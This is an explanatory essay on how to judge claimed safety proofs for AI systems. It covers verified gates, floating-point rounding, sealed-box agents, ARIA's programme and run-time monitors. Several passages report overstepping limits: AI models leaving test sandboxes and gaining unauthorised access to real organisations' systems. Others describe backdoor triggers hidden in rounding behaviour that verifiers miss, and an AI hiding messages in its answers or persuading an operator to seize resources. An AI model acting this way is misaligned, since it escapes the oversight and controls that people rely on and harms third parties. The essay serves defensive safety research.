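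The judge also has to multiply d by the number of uses, including every attempt by an attacker. The chance of at least one failure in N uses is at most N × d, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose a service that handles a billion queries a day must have no more than a 1% chance of causing a particular catastrophe in a year. This rule requires d to be at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even at 95% confidence and with no change in how people use the service, showing this by sampling would take 300 years' worth of queries without a failure.

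## Which model the proof is about

A failure probability applies to only one function, and the function in a proof often differs from the one customers use. A prover may change the model to make a proof possible. Computers may calculate something slightly different from the mathematics in the proof, and the developer may update the model a week later.

### Models built to be provable

One approach is to choose an architecture that suits the proof. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers in which a change to the input cannot grow as it passes through the network. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. The limits for successive layers multiply, so if each of 32 layers could double a change, the limit for the whole network would be about four billion. Hu and colleagues keep K at 1 in every layer, mainly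 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without stretching them. One class's lead over another can then shrink by at most about 1.41 times the change in the input. If the top class leads by 0.5, no change smaller than 0.35 can alter the answer. Checking this takes one run of the network per image, whereas randomised smoothing may take 100,000.

The largest of these models has two billion weights. On ImageNet it is right on 57.0% of photographs, and provably right on 41.2% for all changes smaller than 0.14. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 1 is right on 41.0% and provably right on 22.4%. The best ordinary classifiers are right about 90% of the time. Larger networks do better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and provable accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

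These theorems are about real trained weights, but the weights belong to a substitute model that performs much worse than the leading one. The substitute also has no attention, because Hu and colleagues found no straightforward way to limit how much attention amplifies a change in its input. A developer who used this approach for language models would have to replace attention, their central mechanism, and still match their performance.

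### Networks rewritten as code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI tools to turn what a neural network has learned into verified code. They expect no loss of performance, because the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. Once trained, the network is only one of many ways to carry out the calculation.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can express as code. If so, the method would work best on the most dangerous systems. But the 2023 paper says a network may need to be at least as capable as AGI before it can convert all its own knowledge, and that may be too late. The alternative is to have other AI tools analyze the network and extract its knowledge.

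In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues automated this for small recurrent networks. For each task, they trained the smallest network they could find that made no mistakes, then looked for patterns in its memory. In a network that adds binary numbers, the memory states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the digit to carry. Their program replaced the clusters with those two digits and searched for a short formula linking them. It produced correct Python code for 32 of 62 tasks. All 62 were simple operations on lists of numbers, and the researchers had already dropped any task their networks could not learn perfectly.

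Language models are much messier. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had an AI system write Python programs to imitate attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They tested the programs in three language models with up to three billion weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests stayed about the same until the researchers had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

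Part of this success came from heads that do little. In GPT-2, deleting the same heads worked almost as well as replacing them, until about half were gone. The programs also reproduce only each head's attention pattern, so the rest of the model was still a neural network. Generating all the programs cost about $150, so expense is unlikely to stop researchers from going further.

A developer who has extracted a program can deploy it in place of the network. A proof about the program then applies to the product, and the developer only has to compare the program's performance with the network's. If the developer keeps the network, the proof also has to cover the difference between the two. Suppose the program's risk score never exceeds 0.7 and the safety limit is 0.8. The network is safe too if someone proves its score is within 0.1 of the program's for every input in E. High agreement on a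 test set does not prove this.

### Unverified models behind a verified gate

A developer can also prove something about the software around the model rather than the model itself. ARIA's programme takes this approach, using gatekeepers (also called shields) that block any action that breaks a rule.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for language-model agents. People write the safety rules as logical formulas. Before each action, a solver combines the current state, the proposed action and the rules into one formula, and the action goes ahead if the formula contains no contradiction. If the rules hold at the start and after every permitted action, they hold for any number of steps, as with the safety certificates for controllers.

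The absence of a contradiction shows only that the action could have a safe result. This is enough only if the state and the action settle every detail the rules mention. Suppose a rule limits payments to $100 and the agent proposes to pay an invoice without stating the amount. A payment of $50 would fit the rule, so the formula contains no contradiction, but the invoice may be for $5,000. A safer gate uses the solver to check whether the action could break a rule, and blocks the action unless the solver shows that it could not.

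The theorem also assumes that the solver receives a faithful description of each action, that the model cannot tamper with the rules, and that no action bypasses the gate. *PACE* (2026), which describes another system for agents that use tools, attaches 14 numbered assumptions to its guarantees about the running system and also lists the premises that no automatic check covers. Anyone judging a proof should ask for both lists, because the second shows what people have to check themselves.

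*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) provides machine-checked theorems about the program that calls the model. That program records where each piece of data came from and controls how untrusted data can affect what the agent does. On a benchmark of banking tasks, attacks on an agent built this way succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. These two attacks do not contradict the theorems, because limiting the flow of information does not rule out every kind of attack.

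Gates can greatly reduce performance. CaMeL, an earlier defence that separates trusted from untrusted data, loses half its usefulness on this benchmark when its policy checks are on. Garby and Gordon's agent, whose protection is always on, was about as useful as CaMeL without those checks. The loss depends heavily on the design, so the developer should measure it for the system it sells.

A judge can test whether a theorem is about the model by imagining the model replaced with a program that outputs random text. If the theorem still holds, it is about the gate. Such a theorem can still qualify as a proof about the whole deployed system, provided the property is strong enough and the system still performs well with the gate in place. This is feasible for rules about payments and file access. A gate that blocks harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has written.

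### Rounding errors

Even a proof about the exact released weights may not describe what the computer does with them. Mathematicians treat weights as exact numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest.

The result of a sum can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, because 1,001 has four significant digits, and subtracting 1,000 then gives 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. The same thing happens in the standard 64-bit format with 2⁵³ (about nine million billion) in place of 1,000.

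That order changes in ordinary use. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and providers process many users' requests in batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. A user can therefore get different replies to the same prompt at busy and quiet times, even when the software always picks the most likely token. *BlockLock* (2026) explains that once a rounding difference changes which token is picked, the rest of the reply diverges. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, the choice of experts can depend on other users' requests. Strictly speaking, M then includes those requests.

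Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can break a verified property. They took images that a small classifier provably got right and dimmed them until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched the region the verifier had proved safe for an image that the running network would misclassify. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts across five ways of running the network, including 32 of 64 attempts on the implementation with the largest rounding errors.

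An attacker who designs the weights can do far more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added hidden units to a network that reads handwritten digits. One unit adds 512 ones, then a huge number, then subtracts the huge number. In that order the result is 512, the exact answer. If the computer starts with the huge number, rounding erases each 1 and the result is 0. The attacker uses the 0 to switch on bad behaviour that does not occur when the network is computed exactly.

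In one of these networks, the trigger was a change from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which cut accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed a precision trigger of this kind. They all also missed the unit with 512 ones, though its bad behaviour never appeared in the eight computing environments the researchers tried. Every verifier caught an easier trigger, which something as ordinary as a change in batch size could activate. On one graphics-processor set-up, accuracy was 98.11% when the network processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

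The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has sabotaged. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers. Among the certified test images, Murray found none at the usual sizes of change and some only for changes of about two millionths or less. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 7.9% of the certificates for one of them were false. A judge should therefore worry most about this gap when the developer, or anyone else who could have changed the weights, has a reason to cheat.

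Long replies may be an exception. If rounding can raise the probability of each token by 1%, it can raise the probability of a 100-token reply by a factor of about 2.7, and that of a 1,000-token reply by a factor of about 21,000. This worst case is very unlikely, but a proof has to allow for it or rule it out. Without a bound on the rounding, a failure probability of one in a million, proved in exact arithmetic, would give little assurance about long replies.

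### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray also offers a fix for small networks. The method calculates the most that rounding could shift the outputs for any input in the region, and requires the leading class to be ahead by that much more. If the exact proof needs a lead of 0.30 and rounding could remove 0.05, the new proof needs 0.35. Five of the six models lost few certificates. For the sixth, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the share of images with a certificate fell by 27.2 percentage points, though measurements made before deployment recovered much of the loss.

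Leading language models are well outside the method's range. It covers simple layered networks in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but it proved nothing in the 16-bit format that Murray tested, and developers usually run language models in 16 bits or fewer. The theory also leaves out fused operations, in which a chip combines several steps and rounds differently. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so that verifier's proofs about VGG-16 do not strictly cover the network as a computer runs it.

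Deterministic inference, in which the same input always produces the same output, makes the problem easier. Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model generate text quickly, rechecks the tokens in a fixed order, and goes back if they differ. *BlockLock* fixes the batch size instead. All these methods slow inference somewhat or take engineering effort. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact reproducibility for large models is a tractable engineering problem.

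A deterministic system still rounds, so it does not compute the exact function. But there is only one calculation to analyse, and Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can bound it correctly by following the same order of operations and rounding rules.

Quantisation can remove the discrepancy altogether. A quantised network restricts its weights and intermediate values to multiples of a fixed step. In a scheme that Jia and Rinard suggest, if both are multiples of 0.1, every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the accumulated error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. But the quantised network is a different model from the original, so the proof has to be about the quantised weights, and the developer has to repeat the performance comparison with them.

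### Changes after the proof

Developers keep changing their systems after release. Whether a proof survives depends on which part of the claim the change affects.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them M. A proof still applies only if it covers a range of weights that includes the new ones. For example, the output of the small network checked by hand earlier never exceeds 2, and the property allowed 3. If each of the four weights leading into its hidden units changes by up to 0.25, the input to each unit changes by at most 0.5 and the output by at most 1. The output therefore stays at or below 3, so one proof covers every such version. In a deep network, the bounds on these changes multiply from layer to layer, so the permitted range of weights will probably be tiny. Fine-tuning is also meant to change behaviour, which makes a large safety margin less likely to hold.

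Differential verification compares two networks directly by proving a limit on how far apart their outputs can be over a region of inputs. Researchers have used it to compare networks with their quantised or pruned versions (pruning deletes weights that matter little). If the limit is smaller than the safety margin, the original network's safety proof also holds for the modified version. Murray notes that this work assumes exact arithmetic for both networks.

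The table separates proofs about weights from proofs about a gate, because the same update can invalidate one and leave the other intact.

| Change | Proof about the weights | Proof about the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Redo, unless the proof covers the new weights | Keep |
| Quantisation or new hardware | Redo, or prove a limit on the difference | Keep, if the gate itself still runs as before |
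| New system prompt | Keep, if E includes the prompt | Keep |
| New tool | Keep for text outputs, if E includes anything the tool may return | Redo for the tool's actions |
| Memory between conversations | Keep for each conversation, if E includes the stored text | Redo, if the model can write to memory without passing the gate |
| Successor model | Redo | Keep, but test the assumptions again |

A system prompt is part of the model's input, so a proof for every possible prompt also covers a new one, but a proof for one fixed prompt does not. In the shutdown experiments, adding one instruction sharply changed Grok 4's behaviour, and removing such an instruction could undo a guarantee just as easily.

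Tools and memory are harder because they also change what an output can do. A command that a model writes in a chat window has no effect by itself, but the same text can delete files once the developer connects a tool that runs commands. A proof about the model's text may still be valid after that change, but any proof about effects in the world needs a new world model. With memory, text that an attacker plants today can affect a conversation next month, so a proof that treats conversations as separate doesn't cover attacks spread over several of them.

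A gate's theorem applies to any model, but its assumptions may not hold for every model. The claim that a model cannot tamper with the gate may be true of the current model and false of a successor that is better at finding security flaws. The developer should therefore repeat the attacks on the gate with each new model.

No algorithm can decide, for every altered agent, whether it is safe. The judge should therefore ask for a written promise to release only versions that have a proof, and for a list of the changes that require a new proof.

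### Checking a proof of a closed model

The strongest models have closed weights, which only the developer and its partners can read. An outsider has to confirm that the proof is valid for a particular set of weights and that the service runs those weights.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid most of this difficulty. An outsider can run the proof checker on the published file and then run the model from the same file. But if the best model at the time is closed, a proof about an open one may fail the requirement that the model be state of the art.

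For a closed model, evaluators embedded in the company could run the checker on the real weights and publish a hash of them, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluators, but not the developer's account of the result.

A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need for that trust. It is a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The developer would publish the hash of the weights, then show that the checker accepts the safety proof for weights with that hash. Producing a zero-knowledge proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, a serious obstacle for the largest models. Most zero-knowledge systems also work with whole numbers, so a quantised model would be the natural subject of the safety proof. The developer can keep the weights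 secret but has to publish the specification and the assumptions, because outsiders cannot judge a theorem they cannot read.

None of this shows which weights answer a customer's request. *DiFR* explains that with deterministic software on fixed hardware, a verifier can rerun the model once and check that the results match exactly. An embedded evaluator could do this for a random sample of requests. But many services mix different chips and software, so their results will not match exactly.

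*TAO* (2025) allows for this by accepting small differences in each operation and narrowing any dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check. Worst-case rounding limits alone would accept either 512 or 0 from the sabotaged unit described above, so TAO also uses tighter thresholds based on measured errors.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run a program only if it has a valid proof. Such chips would ensure that the program being run is the one that was certified, but they list a framework for this hardware among the problems still to be solved.

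This checking takes time, and leading models are soon overtaken. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken both by late 2026. A proof that takes a year to complete on finished weights will probably be about a model that no longer leads. Provers could design the proof alongside the model, or automate it so they can rerun it on each new version. The judge should record when the developer fixed the weights and when the proof appeared, and compare the model with its rivals at the time the proof appeared.

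## Proofs that hold only in a constrained environment

A proof about the right weights can still cover very little if E, the range of situations in the claim, is small. Keeping E small helps provers because they can describe a small world completely. In a gridworld, they can list every square and every move. A simulator is closer to reality but is still a program. Sealed rooms and industrial sites are real places with boundaries, whereas nobody can describe where the open internet ends.

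As with a program extracted from a network, a theorem about a simulator carries over to the real machine only if someone bounds the difference between the two. If a simulated robot arm stays at least 10 centimetres from a person, and the real gap never differs from the simulated one by more than 3 centimetres, the real arm stays at least 7 centimetres away.

Many simulators work well in practice without a certified limit on how far they can depart from reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the example of a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has certified how far the springs can depart from the rubber,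 so a safety proof about the simulated robot would not transfer to the real one.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) restricts the real environment so that an agent gains nothing from power outside it. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its reward only in the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

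Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent has earned a reward of 0.8 on each of the first 60, for a total of 48. If it persuades the operator to leave and take over a data centre on its behalf, its total stays at 48 whatever happens outside. If it keeps working at the same rate, it finishes with 80. An agent that cared about later episodes might prefer the data centre, because controlling its own rewards could increase them for years.

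BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could get this wrong. It might theorize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second theory, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the stored number.

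The design therefore favours theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of 10²⁰. A theory in which outside events affect the rewards has to track the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. Cohen and colleagues assume this holds for every sufficiently accurate theory of that kind. Their evidence is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.

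The safety theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the theories the agent considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It shows that, from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with theories under which it has no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

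Both the incentives and the memory argument depend on the closed door. If the builders overlooked a network cable, the agent's messages could affect people outside, who could change its rewards before the episode ended. An accurate theory would have to include this route, so the memory penalty would no longer favour the harmless theories. An agent that understood its situation better would have more reason to seek power outside.

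Even with a perfect seal, the guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, but they argue this only informally. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The agent earns its reward for convincing the operator, so it may give a persuasive wrong answer that does damage after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct such errors by trial and error, but this is less reassuring if the first error is a dangerous drug.

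A useful box has to let answers out, and a capable system could hide a message in its choice of answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. With 1,023 acceptable answers and the option to decline, the choice could convey 10 bits. A free-form reply of 1,000 tokens, with 100 sensible choices for each, could convey more than 6,600 bits. The method therefore suits problems with exact answers much better than requests for advice.

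### Isolation in practice

Events in 2026 showed that people have to test whether an environment is actually isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It also notes that, nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

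In its tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. A theorem about Claude's behaviour in an isolated network would not apply to these runs, because they took place outside the environment E that the theorem assumes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The incident is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour, not about whether isolation works.

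Detection was also slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed in September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents.

The chance of leaving E has to go into the overall failure probability. If nobody knows what the system does outside E, the safe assumption is that it fails there:

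Pr(failure) ≤ d + Pr(the system leaves E)

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Suppose a prover established d = 10⁻⁶ for an isolated network that leaked at that rate. The overall bound would be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it would come from the leak, so proving a smaller d would hardly help until the developer improved the isolation. The true leak rate could be higher, because the three incidents include only leaks that ended in a break-in.

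Part of the problem was how the models behaved outside the test environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as blaming a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The leak would have been much less harmful if the models had stopped when they saw signs of a real network. A developer can count on a model to do this only if the proof also covers its behaviour on real networks.

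### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to prove safety in specified real-world domains is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British agency ARIA has run since 2024. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes two original aims. The programme set out to show that leading AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

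In April 2025, University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees in domains including balancing supply and demand on electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. These domains suit the middle reading of the environment criterion. For example, a grid operator can state the permitted voltages, and an outsider can check the readings.

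The programme then changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI for the work. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

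In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not be made openly available, but developers had since released such AI openly. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The first-phase industrial projects continue, and the whole programme is due to end in 2027.

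Results in the industrial domains are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA does not report a leading model running any of these operations under a proved bound.

ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. This work has a good precedent in a US military research programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

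Under the new direction, a successful proof would be about a gate, such as a firewall, rather than about the models. A verified firewall could protect a power station from every model that attacks it in the ways the proof covers. Verified containment software could support a claim of isolation, provided that the operators connected everything correctly. The proof would not rule out an error like Anthropic's misconfiguration unless it also covered the configuration.

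### Can people model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about physical outcomes are unattainable in the near term because proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not cause the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars to fail, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

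Dickson's harder example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

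Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already have a theory covering everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models for bridges, chips and engines. Engineers also know the conditions under which each model is valid. A proof can set limits on a system's behaviour without simulating every moment. For example, a weight on an ideal spring can never move further from its resting point than √(2W/k), where W is its total energy and k is the stiffness of the spring. With W = 1 joule and k = 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight keeps moving.

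Other commenters doubted that this would extend to intelligent systems. One pointed out that the rules for building bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down by exploiting whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering standards would not withstand powerful adversaries, but saw this as a reason to make the models more rigorous.

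He also narrowed the claim to building synthesis machines that provably make only DNA sequences an authority has approved, rather than proving which sequences are safe. This is much easier to specify, because the machine has to check a digital signature instead of predicting disease. The authority still has to decide which sequences to approve, and the proof cannot correct a bad decision.

Dalrymple had conceded part of Dickson's point in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He wrote that nobody will have enough information to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, but that people can prove limits on the probability that one will. If the limits are too loose to justify confidence, the system stays in its box, and the project fails to produce anything useful but doesn't cause a disaster. He called building the framework for world models "the hard part".

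The fullest reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, draws on discussions with Dalrymple. It argues that a world model can be sound without being precise. A sound model allows everything the real world might do, and may also allow things it never does. Suppose a sound model gives only a range for tomorrow's electricity demand, 30 to 40 gigawatts. A schedule that works for every demand in that range will work for the actual demand, so nobody has to predict the exact figure. But if poor data widened the range to 20 to 60 gigawatts, there might be no affordable schedule that worked for all of it.

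The reply applies the same idea to viruses. One would check whether any protein in the virus could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in, rather than simulate a body. A virus with 30 proteins and human cells displaying 3,000 would give 90,000 pairs to check. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had mentioned others, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell. According to the reply, the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

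Now that AI is good at finding proofs, the dispute is about modelling and specification, where the two sides are closer than they first appear. The reply recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not consider it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dickson also rejects proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people. Neither side therefore gives much support to a claim that a general-purpose assistant in open use has been proved safe.

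Safety is harder still to prove for agents on the internet, although everything they touch there is software. In another comment on Dickson's post, a reader asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere else. Each message might be harmless on its own, and the prover does not have the code of every server the program could contact. One could forbid all outside effects, but the agent would then be back in a closed environment.

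### Detecting when the assumptions fail

A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If electricity demand reaches 42 gigawatts when the model's limit is 40, the monitor can switch the system to a cautious backup plan. The guarantee then depends less on the model being right in advance and more on the monitor detecting the violation in time and the backup being safe.

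*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to apply this to a controller that nobody can verify. An advanced controller, which could be a large neural network, runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still recover from whatever it does. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, needs 1 metre to stop, and travels 20 centimetres in each control step of a tenth of a second. At 1.3 metres from a wall, another step would leave 1.1 metres, so the advanced controller can continue. At 1.1 metres, another step would leave only 0.9, so the backup controller brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

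The proof assumes accurate distances, working brakes and a floor that is not slippery, but it assumes nothing about the neural network. It covers any length of operation, even though each check looks only two steps ahead. However, this approach works only where a safe fallback exists. An agent cannot undo sending a confidential file to a stranger, so its monitor has to stop the message before it is sent.

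A monitor also detects only violations that change what it measures, so an attacker who understands it may be able to break an assumption unnoticed. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* combines monitors that each estimate the probability that one assumption holds. If a proof needs two assumptions, with probabilities of 99% and 98%, both hold with probability at least 97%. Omohundro hoped that infrastructure could detect attempts to push a system outside the range where its models are valid, and Ammann lists run-time monitoring among the capabilities that ARIA still wants researchers to develop.

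### A test for the boundary

Four questions help a judge decide whether a restricted environment E is acceptable. Is the boundary of E stated so that an outsider can check it? Can the system leave E by itself, or can a user or attacker push it out? If it left, would someone notice in time to act? Does the system do its useful work inside E? The answers below are original analysis of typical cases.

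| Environment | Checkable boundary | Ways out | Detection | Useful work inside E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Yes | None within the theorem | Not needed | Research only |
| Simulator | Yes | Using the result on a real machine | Needs sensors on that machine | Design and training |
| Sealed room | Yes | Leaks, and the answers people take out | Needs tests of the seal | Producing answers, but not using them |
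| Electricity grid | Yes, as limits on measurements | Faults, extreme weather and attacks | Often possible | Yes |
| Open internet | Only for the model's inputs, not its effects | Effects on systems outside the world model | Often too late | Yes |

The developer should define the boundary of the environment E with specific limits, such as a range of demand, a list of permitted tools and a maximum delay between sensor readings. Phrases such as "normal operating conditions" are too vague, because after an accident the developer can always say that conditions were abnormal. The developer should also report how often the system has left E in trials and how long the monitors took to detect this.

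A safety proof often covers only part of what the product does. Suppose a developer proves that an assistant is safe when it handles refund requests at one retailer, but 40% of customers also ask about something else. If the assistant answers those other questions, the proof does not cover those conversations. If it passes them to a person, the proof can still hold, but the developer has to count the extra staff and delays when comparing the assistant's performance with that of an unrestricted model.

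## Testing the simplifying assumptions

Besides limiting the environment, a safety theorem takes things for granted about the agent, how developers trained it and the people who work with it. The judge has to examine these assumptions separately from the proof, and can do so in five steps:

1. List every hypothesis, including those hidden in definitions.
2. Sort them into conventions, measurable facts and idealisations.
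3. Check that they can all be true together.
4. Check that the conclusion is not among them.
5. Weaken each one and see whether the result degrades gradually or collapses.

A proof that opens with "let U be the user's utility function" assumes a single user whose preferences are consistent and don't change. Definitions can also hide stronger assumptions, such as Nayebi's rule that every new agent inherits the same five utilities.

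Conventions, such as scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1, simplify the mathematics without weakening the result. Measurable facts, such as a limit on how often supervisors make mistakes, can get the middle grade for assumptions or better. Idealisations, such as unlimited computing power, get only the lenient grade, though provers can sometimes raise it by adding a tolerance. For example, no trained model always picks the best action, but one might always pick an action within 1% of the best, so a proof could assume that instead.

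A proof that starts from contradictory assumptions can reach any conclusion, including that the model is safe. Suppose a proof assumes that a filter blocks every message about explosives and never blocks a chemistry lesson. Some chemistry lessons are about explosives, so no filter can do both, and a theorem that relies on both assumptions applies to no filter. Contradictions in real proofs are harder to see. For example, no choice of the five weights can meet all of Nayebi's conditions once γ reaches 1/11, even though the conditions look harmless. The judge should ask for one concrete system, however small, that satisfies every assumption.

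A proof can also assume its conclusion in different words. For example, if a proof assumes that a model always reports its plans honestly, it follows immediately that asking the model will reveal any plot. When a conclusion follows that quickly from one assumption, the judge should ask whether someone who doubted the conclusion would have any reason to accept the assumption.

Weakening an assumption shows how much the result depends on it. In the off-switch game, for example, if the human can make mistakes, the result holds only when the robot is uncertain enough about its action.

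### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They assume that the true theory is on a list of candidates. If an action is safe enough even under the most pessimistic theory on the list, then it is safe enough, because the true theory predicts no more harm than that. With a long enough list, though, some theory will predict disaster for almost any action, so the method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible.

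The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories by updated probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and predict a 1%, 4%, 50% and 90% chance of harm, respectively. At α = 0.05, the system keeps the top three, so its bound on the chance of harm is their highest prediction, 50%, although the weighted average across all four theories is 7.6%. At α = 0.1, it also drops the third theory, and the bound falls to 4%.

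The theorem says that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept, for any action at any time. The data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. With a prior of one in 1,000 and δ = 1%, any α below 10⁻⁵ is small enough.

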